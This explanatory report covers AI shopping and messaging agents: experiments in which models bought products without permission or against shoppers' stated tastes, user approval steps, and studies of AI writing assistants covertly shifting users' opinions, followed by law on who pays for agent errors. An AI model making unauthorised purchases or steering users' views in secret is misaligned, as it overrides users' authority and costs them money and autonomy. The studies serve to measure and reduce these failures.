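When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the 16 models still bought between 39 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 87 percent of the time (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B). When the description stated that the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still bought it 89 percent of the time on average. Purchases fell almost to zero when the price was 20 percent above the shopper's stated limit, but under permissive instructions the models seemed to treat any price below the limit as equally acceptable.

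The models' instructions partly explain why they bought so readily. They were told that the user wanted the purchase completed and did not want to be contacted unless it was truly necessary, and that an agent that stopped at a recommendation had not finished the task. A person given the same instructions might also have bought the product. When the models were instead told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, every model held back in nearly all the cases where evidence about the product was weak, but also in many where people would have let it buy. A user who tells an agent not to bother them is therefore probably giving it more authority than they realise.

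The 15 people often disagreed, so no single setting would have suited them all. But Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could learn one person's limits from 30 to 40 of their answers, then predict with about 79 percent accuracy whether they would allow an automatic purchase. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. The people were also judging purchases for invented shoppers, and might set different limits when spending their own money.

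The researchers also tried having a second, cheaper model check each purchase before it went through. If that model judged that the product information didn't address the shopper's concern, the agent had to ask the shopper. This stopped every purchase with weak evidence, and at the most permissive setting it led to only about a quarter as many questions as asking every time. When the buying model judged its own evidence, it caught only 60 percent of those purchases. The second model's test was easy, though, because the researchers had deliberately removed or contradicted the information it was checking for, and a real product page would be less clear-cut.

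### Do people refuse when an agent asks?

An approval step protects the user only if the user sometimes says no. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were needed for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

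One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. People in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | A model screened the actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
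| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who reviewed every action approved 40 percent of the extra ones. The screening model passed all seven extra actions to its users, who approved nearly half. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was at work. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw.

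Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user who agrees to an action has authorised it, even if it wasn't part of the original request. In the first group, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which sounds more like help than overreach. Only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. About a third approved each of the other actions, including the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Some people may have wanted these things and others may have clicked without thinking, but we can't tell which from the experiment. The day was also fictional, so the participants had nothing at stake.

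In this experiment, the group that received the most approval requests was the hardest to persuade. The people who had set their own rules saw far fewer requests and approved more, perhaps because having written rules made them feel that the system had already dealt with the dangerous actions. These results run against a criticism often made of approval steps, that people tire of frequent requests and start approving without reading. That worry is still reasonable. Yan cites earlier research on consent requests that supports it, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show what happens after months of approving an agent's actions every day.

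Screening by a model seems to offer the best tradeoff of the three. It cut the number of requests by almost half, while the share of extra actions blocked fell only from 60 to 54 percent.

### When is it worth asking?

The rule for clarifying questions also works for approvals. The agent should ask when q × L > c, where q is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of asking. Pochampally and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than language models, to Horvitz's principles for interfaces that share control with the user.

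The cost c needs some thought. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which at $30 an hour is worth about 7 cents. If that were the whole cost, an agent should ask about nearly everything. But those people were already looking at the screen, and a message that interrupts someone at work or at dinner costs more than the seconds it takes to answer. Suppose the interruption is worth $1 to avoid:

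| | Returnable $4 item | Non-refundable $400 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (q) | 20% | 5% |
| Loss from a mistake (L) | At most $4 | $400 |
| Expected loss (q × L) | At most $0.80 | $20 |
| Cost of asking (c) | $1 | $1 |
| What the agent should do | Buy | Ask |

The user can lose at most $4 on the cheap item, because they can throw it away if returning it is too much trouble. The agent should ask about the ticket even though it is a quarter as likely to be wrong about that purchase. It should ask unless the chance of a mistake is below 0.25 percent (1 ÷ 400), compared with 25 percent for the $4 item.

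This assumes that the user always catches the mistake, and Yan's results suggest that people don't. If d is the share of mistakes that the user would catch when asked, the rule becomes

q × d × L > c

If d is 60 percent, asking about the ticket is still worth $12, well above the cost of asking. Asking about the small item is worth at most 48 cents.

A user who gets too many requests may catch fewer mistakes, which would lower d. Suppose a user makes 19 of the $4 purchases and buys one ticket in a day, and catches 90 percent of mistakes when asked once but only 40 percent when asked 20 times. If the agent asks only about the ticket, it saves the user an expected $18 for a $1 interruption. If it asks about everything, it saves $8 on the ticket and about $6 on the rest, at a cost of $20. The extra requests would then be worse than useless, because they also make the user less likely to catch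 a mistake with the ticket. The 90 and 40 percent are invented, and designers of approval steps most need to know how quickly users' attention really declines.

The rule also handles non-financial losses poorly. Mac lost no money when his bank balances appeared in the company chat, and the students lost none when their email went out. An agent that counts only dollars would treat both actions as safe to take without asking. A user who minds losing control would have to assign that loss a dollar value, and the students' answers suggest that the value should be high for anything that reaches another person.

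Agents currently seem more likely to ask too little than too much. Of the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 4.2 percent were about agents that took a consequential step without asking, and 1.2 percent were about agents that asked needlessly. Survey participants also rated needless questions among the least serious of the 23 failures. People who write about agents online may be unusually tolerant of interruptions, but in the incidents with the emails, the bikini and the keyboard, the users all expected a question and never got one.

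Users can't rely on an agent to apply the rule itself, because it would need good estimates of q and L. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, as in UnderSpecBench, the stakes made little difference. Agents overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9 percent) as when it wouldn't (20.8 percent, a difference that could be chance). The harness can apply a cruder version that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It could let the agent search, compare and fill a basket freely, but require approval for anything that goes to another person, can't be undone or costs more than a set amount, whatever the method of payment.

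For the lunch with Priya, the user would approve the invitation and, if the shop doesn't take returns, the candle. The agent could put both on one screen, with the recipient, the full text, the price and the return policy. That interrupts the user once instead of twice, and they are more likely to read the screen.

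## Do users take on the wording, opinions and choices of the agents they rely on?

Suppose the user approves the invitation with "Can't wait to catch up!" and then approves the agent's next fifty messages too. Four things could follow, and any of them can happen without the others:

| What changes | With the lunch | Where most of the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Priya gets a bright note instead of the user's usual four words | Autocomplete |
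| The user's opinion | The user comes to share a view that the agent put in a draft | Autocomplete and chat |
| Checking | The user approves invitations without reading them | Advice in chat |
| Skill | The user finds it harder to write to Priya unaided | Very little direct evidence |

The results below come from studies of autocomplete and chat, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for agents. An agent writes the whole message, whereas autocomplete suggests only the next few words as a person types.

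### Writing that sounds like everyone else's

Software that finishes people's sentences makes their writing more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. A little over half saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed. Accepted suggestions made up 53 percent of the text for Indian participants and 42 percent for Americans.

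The researchers represented the meaning of each text as a list of 3,072 numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. With suggestions, Indian participants moved towards the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.12 by which Americans moved towards the Indians', though both shifts are small.

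Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who had them wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth, which would describe many festivals equally well.

The leave request is the task closest to an agent's work. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess the writer's country from the email. It was right 83 percent of the time for unaided emails and 60 percent for those written with suggestions. Of the 65 people who had suggestions, 36 were Indian, so always guessing "India" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The program could therefore barely tell the two countries' writers apart when they had suggestions. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries. But with only 118 emails, the percentages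 are imprecise.

Nobody had instructed GPT-4o to favour American habits, but its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. It made Indian suggestions once the participant's own words gave an Indian context. This is the same kind of model default that fills in Priya's lunch, and the user's words can override it if they come early enough. An agent that drafts a message from a one-line request has few of the user's words to work from, so it could pull the text further from the user's style than autocomplete does. But it could stay much closer to that style if its context includes the user's old messages to Priya.

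A change in wording matters most if it changes what the recipient thinks of the sender. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore defines distortion by how readers see the writer and the writer's views, rather than by how much the text has changed. By that standard, replacing "lunch Thursday?" with "Would Thursday suit you for lunch?" may be harmless between colleagues, but a friend of twenty years might wonder whether something is wrong.

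### Can writing a view make someone hold it?

The best-known early experiment on this question is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

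People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group.

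Haste explains only part of this shift. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent wholly from the model. The fastest writers shifted most, but the posts of people who spent four to six minutes also leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 30 percent of participants thought the suggestions were unbalanced when they contradicted the participant's own opinion, and only 10 percent thought so when they supported it.

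Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask about people's opinions beforehand. Several of the same researchers fixed this weakness in two later experiments, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those who wrote unaided.

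In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's stayed the same. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

### Why writing may differ from reading

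In the first of these experiments, another group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing unaided. Their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the same arguments as suggestions while they typed, so the information in the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect.

Williams-Ceci offers three explanations from older psychology, all quoted by Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own text, as an observer would (self-perception). Or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily (biased scanning). The experiments weren't designed to decide between these explanations.

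*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how an opinionated assistant affects an earlier stage of the process, when people come up with ideas. Instead of searching their memory, they evaluate and elaborate on the ideas the assistant presents. A writer who accepts the start of a sentence has to finish it and may never get to the thoughts they would have had otherwise, whereas a reader can dismiss an argument and return to their own view.

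This fits a result from the first experiment, in which about 30 percent of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions also shifted. They can't have inferred a view from sentences they copied, but they may still have written in their own words about the topics that the suggestions raised.

It is unclear how this applies to someone who only approves an agent's finished draft. That person composes nothing, which makes them more like the group that read a list, whose opinions moved less. But they send the message under their own name, so they may later feel bound to defend it. A full draft could also have more influence than a short suggestion because of its length. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

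The experiments are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and 86 percent of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested in 2023 supported the assigned view. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction before the participant's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. An ordinary agent without such an instruction would probably also follow the user.

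Also, most errands, such as inviting someone to lunch, involve little or no opinion for the user to adopt. Restaurant reviews and letters to the council do express opinions. These results are most likely to apply when a user requests something like "a reply to the residents' group about the new cycle lane" without saying what they think, because the agent then has to pick a position or write something noncommittal.

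### Eight weeks of covert argument

The strongest evidence against a large effect on opinion comes from a much longer experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had the same chatbot without that feature. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

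Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The table below compares these results with the 2023 experiment in standard deviations. Its last column shows where someone in the middle of the range of opinion would end up, assuming a normal distribution.

| Experiment | Shift, in standard deviations | New position of the middle person |
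|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, assistant in favour of social media | 0.22 | 59th percentile |
| Same experiment, assistant against it | 0.19 | 58th percentile |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 51st percentile |
| Same experiment, one open conversation | 0.36 | 64th percentile |

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations either way. The true effect could then be as high as 0.12, which is only a third of the effect of the single open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier views, as experiments like this usually do, would narrow the range.

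The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap between their results. In the 2023 study, people had to write about the topic for several minutes and answered the survey soon afterwards. In the eight-week study, they used a chatbot for whatever they liked, so the policy may have come up rarely. They also mostly read the arguments rather than writing them. The results are compatible if influence requires sustained attention to a topic, since users give little of it to an assistant's passing remarks.

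Research on open persuasion supports this reading. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot that drops hints can't supply that much information without revealing that it is trying to persuade.

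Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect of open persuasion remained after a month in a British experiment and about a third in an American one. There are no comparable figures for co-writing, since the autocomplete studies measured only short-term effects.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

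This is reassuring for politics, but less so for the errands people give to agents, because a user who asks "Which restaurant should we go to, and why?" is asking the agent to argue openly for one. The user may also have no prior opinion of the restaurants, whereas most people have some view on economic policy. So agents could influence tastes more easily than political views, though the experiment didn't test this.

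### Accepting the agent's picks

A user who accepts an agent's picks needs to be able to tell good picks from bad ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to do this with chat advice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that over the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. They used the fifth to measure how much participants trusted it by then.

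| How often people followed the assistant | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| They learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| They didn't | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback learned which assistant to trust. Those who didn't found an assistant with a perfect record and one with a very poor record about equally persuasive, and the ten-point gap in the second row doesn't mean that they preferred the worse one. They also turned down the reliable assistant more often than not, which suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart, rather than that they simply relied too much on assistants.

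The questions were so hard that students in a separate test got only 47 percent right with two options to choose from, slightly worse than chance. In the first two experiments, the final question was also the one the participant had felt least sure about, when it makes most sense to listen to someone else. A user knows far more about Priya than these students knew about physics, and so may be less easily swayed. On the other hand, people in the last experiment followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, so users may initially trust an agent more than they would a friend.

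How much feedback users get on an agent's choices depends on the task. They find out at lunch if the restaurant is bad, but Priya will thank them even for a poorly chosen candle, and they never see the better one the agent passed over. The employees in Anthropic's trading experiment had the same difficulty, since they rated the stronger and weaker models' deals as equally fair. Users keep trusting an agent after a mediocre pick, just as they do after failures they don't notice.

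Users can sensibly skip checking some of an agent's work, for the same reason that an agent needn't ask about every $4 item. This becomes over-reliance when they stop checking purchases or messages where a mistake would matter more than the time saved.

The evidence that people adopt the suggested choices themselves is weak. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, three of the 36 Indian participants who wrote with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, while none of the 24 who wrote unaided did, but this difference could easily be chance. If people infer their tastes from their behaviour, as they may with their opinions, a user whose agent keeps booking Italian lunches could come to believe they like Italian food best. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

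### Messages that users regretted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides evidence on what people do with drafts outside experiments. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

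In one of their examples, someone cares about a forest that a developer wants to clear but has no time to write a public comment, so they ask an AI to write it. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, the AI has affected the text they submit but not their beliefs or values.

Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential for any one of these problems. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 percent) showed signs that someone had in fact acted against their own values. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

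Neither figure is a good estimate of harm. The "potential" figure includes people who regularly ask what they should do, even if the advice is right for them. The count of actual cases is probably too low. It includes only people who returned to the same conversation and gave some sign of what had happened, and someone who sends a message and regrets it two days later usually has no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

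When people handed over personal decisions or actions, Claude most often gave them complete scripts. Some of the messages included emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending, and users appeared to send them word for word. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

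The people in Sharma and colleagues' cases had read the text and chosen to send it, and only afterwards discovered that the words weren't theirs. An approval step wouldn't have helped them, though it would have solved the problem for the students who let OpenClaw email a professor and were bothered that they hadn't seen the message first. On Claude.ai, people had to copy the message into another app, which gave them a moment to reconsider. An agent connected to the user's messages removes that moment, so such cases could become more common, but the study didn't cover agents.

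Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but the share was well below average where there were signs that the person had acted against their values. A developer that trained its models only on immediate ratings could therefore reward scripts that people later regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of this worry on 360 invented prompts. They used a preference model, a program that scores outputs during training, to choose among Claude's answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Ordinary training may therefore do little to encourage or discourage models from taking over people's decisions.

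### Skill, time and help

There is little evidence that agents make their users worse at writing or planning. Such an effect is plausible, because the findings of *Reactive Writers* suggest that someone who evaluates drafts all day gets less practice at coming up with ideas. But to show a loss of skill, researchers have to test how people perform after taking the AI away.

In *Borrowed or kept?*, participants write a short essay unaided, then a longer one with AI, then another long one without it. The topics are a ban on private cars in city centres and a four-day week, and half of the participants get them in the opposite order. The experiment compares people who adopt the AI's text directly with people who develop their own ideas first, so it can show whether the way someone uses an assistant affects their next piece of writing. But the final essay comes in the same session, and a quarter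 of an hour is too short for people to lose a skill they have had for decades.

Losing a skill doesn't always harm the person. Sharma and colleagues compare it to giving up navigation by the stars once you have GPS, and count it as disempowering only if the skill is needed to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on that judgment. Phrasing an invitation probably isn't such a skill, but knowing what Priya would enjoy, or what one thinks of the cycle lane, is closer to one. Users also have a practical reason to keep some ability to write, since someone who can no longer compose a tactful message may not notice when the agent's draft is tactless.

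The time saved is easier to measure. With suggestions, Agarwal and colleagues' Indian participants finished each text in an average of 180 seconds instead of 278, and the Americans in 161 instead of 232. Someone who writes 20 such texts a week would save about 33 minutes at the Indian participants' rate, or 24 at the Americans'. The participants were paid a fixed sum, so they had a reason to hurry, and the researchers didn't measure whether recipients would have liked the results. An agent that writes the whole message could save more time.

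AI writing suggestions do more than save time for some people. Indian participants used a narrower range of words than Americans when they wrote unaided, and the suggestions closed that gap. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a loss of the writers' natural style, which is fair when people are writing about Diwali. But someone writing to an American employer in their third language may want to sound American, and would otherwise have to pay an editor or ask a friend.

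Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as severely dependent wrote that they couldn't hold a structure in their head alone. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether relying on Claude caused that difficulty or whether the difficulty led them to rely on Claude. For people who already had it, an agent that finds a free day and books a table may help them invite someone to lunch when they otherwise might not.

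## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy Priya a candle, expecting to spend about $40, and the agent orders a $140 gift box. At least four companies were involved in the order: the agent's maker, the shop, the card network and the bank that issued the card. The shop sent what the agent ordered, and the bank paid what the shop charged. Unless one of these companies has to cover the loss, the user bears it.

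What the user can claim depends on how the mistake came about:

| Case | What happened | Did the user authorise the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad guess | The user named no price, and the agent picked the gift box | Almost certainly yes |
| Broken limit | The user set a limit of $50, and the agent exceeded it | Disputed, and quite possibly yes |
| Theft | A thief stole the card details from the agent's maker and bought the box | No |

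### Sending it back

The quickest remedy is usually to return the item, because most shops accept returns without asking whose mistake it was. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target's ordinary returns policy also covers purchases made through Google's Gemini. For most wrong household orders, the shop's returns policy matters more than the law. It doesn't help with final sales or with a present that had to arrive by a certain date.

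If a return is impossible, the shop's terms matter. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), last updated on 22 March, cover only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. The customer can let such an agent sign in, fill a cart, place orders and start returns, within any limits the customer approves.

Two sentences in Target's terms are hard to reconcile. Under the first, an agent's actions count as the customer's own if they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions". Under the second, purchases by an agent the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you", with no mention of scope. If an agent exceeded an approved limit of $50, the first would favour the customer and the second Target. In a dispute, Target considers the permissions in force at the time and the evidence of authorisation, so a limit recorded in the account should help the customer.

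Futurism's *Damaged Goods* concludes that the customer will pay for any mistake, even when the agent buys a far more expensive version of the right item. That conclusion fits cases where the agent guesses wrong, but it goes too far for cases where the agent breaks a limit.

Press coverage also describes the Gemini agent as Target's own assistant, while the terms call such agents third parties and disclaim responsibility for their conduct. This distinction affects who is at fault, because a shop has given its customer false information if its own agent quotes the wrong price, but has done nothing wrong if the buyer's agent misreads a correct one.

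Most official guidance concerns the shop's own agent. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes summarises what Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026. A retailer is responsible if its agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent, and it can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The authority also suggests having someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. It is less clear who is responsible if ChatGPT or Gemini sends a shopper to a fraudulent shop.

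Walmart also has its own shopping agent, Sparky. Thubron reports that Walmart warns customers to check purchases made with Sparky, because it can make errors, leave things out and misunderstand customers. In Britain, such a warning wouldn't relieve a retailer of its duty to give accurate information.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

If the shop refuses a return, the user can turn to the bank or card company. American law limits customers' losses from unauthorised payments, but gives them much less protection against payments they authorised and regret.

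The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, set the rules for debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a customer who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, and one who reports it within 60 days loses at most $500. After that there is no cap. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

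There is an exception when a customer gives someone a card or password (an "access device") and that person spends more than the customer allowed. Those payments still count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. For example, a parent who lends a teenager a debit card for groceries has to pay if the teenager also buys a games console. The exception doesn't apply if the other person got the card through fraud or robbery.

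Nobody knows yet whether an AI agent falls under this exception. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. But a bank could argue that the user gave the card to the company behind the agent, or that the user made the payment, using the agent as a tool. Under either argument, the user would pay for the gift box, even if the agent exceeded a $50 limit. A user of ChatGPT Wallet might reply that they never handed over an access device, since the agent doesn't receive the real card number. Courts would have to decide whether that matters.

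Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss at $50 unless the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to think that someone may act for them. A shop has such a reason when an agent the user connected sends an order with the user's name, address and card, because the shop can't see a $50 spending limit that the user set only in a chat.

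A person can also lose a claim by benefiting from the arrangement. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man was paid $25 a month to let someone be a secondary user of his card account. He couldn't claim that the charges were unauthorised, even though a third person may have made them. By similar reasoning, a user who gives Priya the candles will find it harder to claim that the purchase was unauthorised.

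The card networks go further than the law requires. Their rules free cardholders from any liability for unauthorised transactions, and allow chargebacks (forced refunds) for problems such as counterfeit or undelivered goods. These rules help if the shop sends the wrong candle, but it isn't clear that they help when the mistake was in the agent's order.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that in November 2026, American Express was the only credit card provider with protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The protection is unusual because it covers mistakes in payments the cardholder had authorised. Mastercard was still asking whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay when an agent buys the wrong item. Its payment tokens tie each agent to a particular user, which helps establish who sent an order but not whether the order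 was what the user wanted.

An agent may also choose how to pay. Some technology companies are building payment systems outside the card networks, often based on digital currencies. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for low fees could use one with weaker protection. The association represents banks, which earn money from cards, but a user would still be wise to check a system's protections before using it to save two dollars on a $140 purchase.

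### The banks' new terms

In October and November 2026, several large American banks rewrote their terms to deal with agents that log in to customers' accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* describe the changes:

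| Bank | Can an outside agent move money? | Who bears the agent's mistakes under the bank's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer, who is taken to authorise everything the agent does |
| Citi | No | The customer, even if someone hacks the agent |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk | The customer |
| PNC | Only with the bank's specific permission | The customer |

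JPMorgan's new agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the banks still let customers share read-only access to their balances and other data. Citi's clause doesn't apply to the bank's own AI tools, so whether a customer pays for a mistake could depend on whose agent made it.

These terms concern bank logins. An agent that pays a shop with a saved card doesn't need to log in to the bank, so the terms may not determine who pays for the gift box. They would matter if the user had given the agent their banking password to pay the bill.

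According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, make the customer responsible even if the agent goes beyond its instructions. The customer must also withdraw the agent's permission in time and keep proof of having done so, and remains liable until the bank has been told. The bank says this is because customers can give and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't see them do so. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

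In its own, milder summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo says that requests sent through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

This is only partly new. The earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), from May, already made customers responsible for everything done by people they let into their accounts, including transactions they "did not want or intend". But while the bank offers tools for limiting what a human delegate can do, an agent that logs in with the customer's password can do everything the customer can. As National Law Review points out, the bank's records also don't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's.

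The banks also have a financial motive for restricting agents, which they mention less often. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that agents could move idle money out of current accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This is a reason to doubt that customers' safety fully explains the restrictions, though the banks' security concerns may still be valid.

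A bank's terms can't remove rights that federal law gives its customers. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) makes this point about the new warnings, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives the rights it creates. If a thief stole a user's debit card details from the agent's maker, the user would therefore have a good argument that the legal cap on liability applies, whatever the bank's terms. The terms will probably have more effect in the case of the broken limit, because the law there is unclear and a customer who has read the terms may not bother to complain.

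### Cancelling the sale

The user could also try to cancel the purchase. Nearly every American state, though not New York, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under the act, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person was aware of the terms, so the shop can generally hold the user to the agent's order.

The same act lets people undo some errors. A person who types 12 instead of 1 in an automated shop, with no chance to correct it, can cancel if they promptly tell the shop, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and haven't used them. But this rule covers a person's own error in dealing with the other side's program. The gift box was an error by the user's agent, and the shop's checkout page probably gave the agent a chance to correct it.

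Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, buyers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. This right applies whether a person or an agent chose the product. The buyer usually pays for the return. Exceptions to the right include goods made to order and hotel bookings for particular dates. Britain has a similar rule.

In European payment law, as in American law, liability depends on whether the payment was authorised. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank must refund unauthorised payments. But a payer can consent in advance to a series of payments, which leaves the same doubt about whether purchases by an agent with standing permission are authorised.

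Downes reports that British payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale, and that this is the main reason fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available there. The rule would prevent many purchases based on bad guesses, because the user would see the $140 before paying. It would also make a later complaint harder, since a user who approved that price can hardly deny authorising it.

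Section 75 also protects British credit card users by making the card company liable, along with the seller, for items costing between £100 and £30,000. Downes thinks it is unclear whether this covers purchases made inside an AI platform. Even if it does, it applies only when the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes the goods, so it doesn't help when a shop delivers exactly what an agent ordered by mistake.

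### Claims against the agent's maker

If neither the shop nor the bank has to pay, the remaining candidate is the company that made the agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects such cases to rely on agency law, product liability and negligence, contracts, or new statutes.

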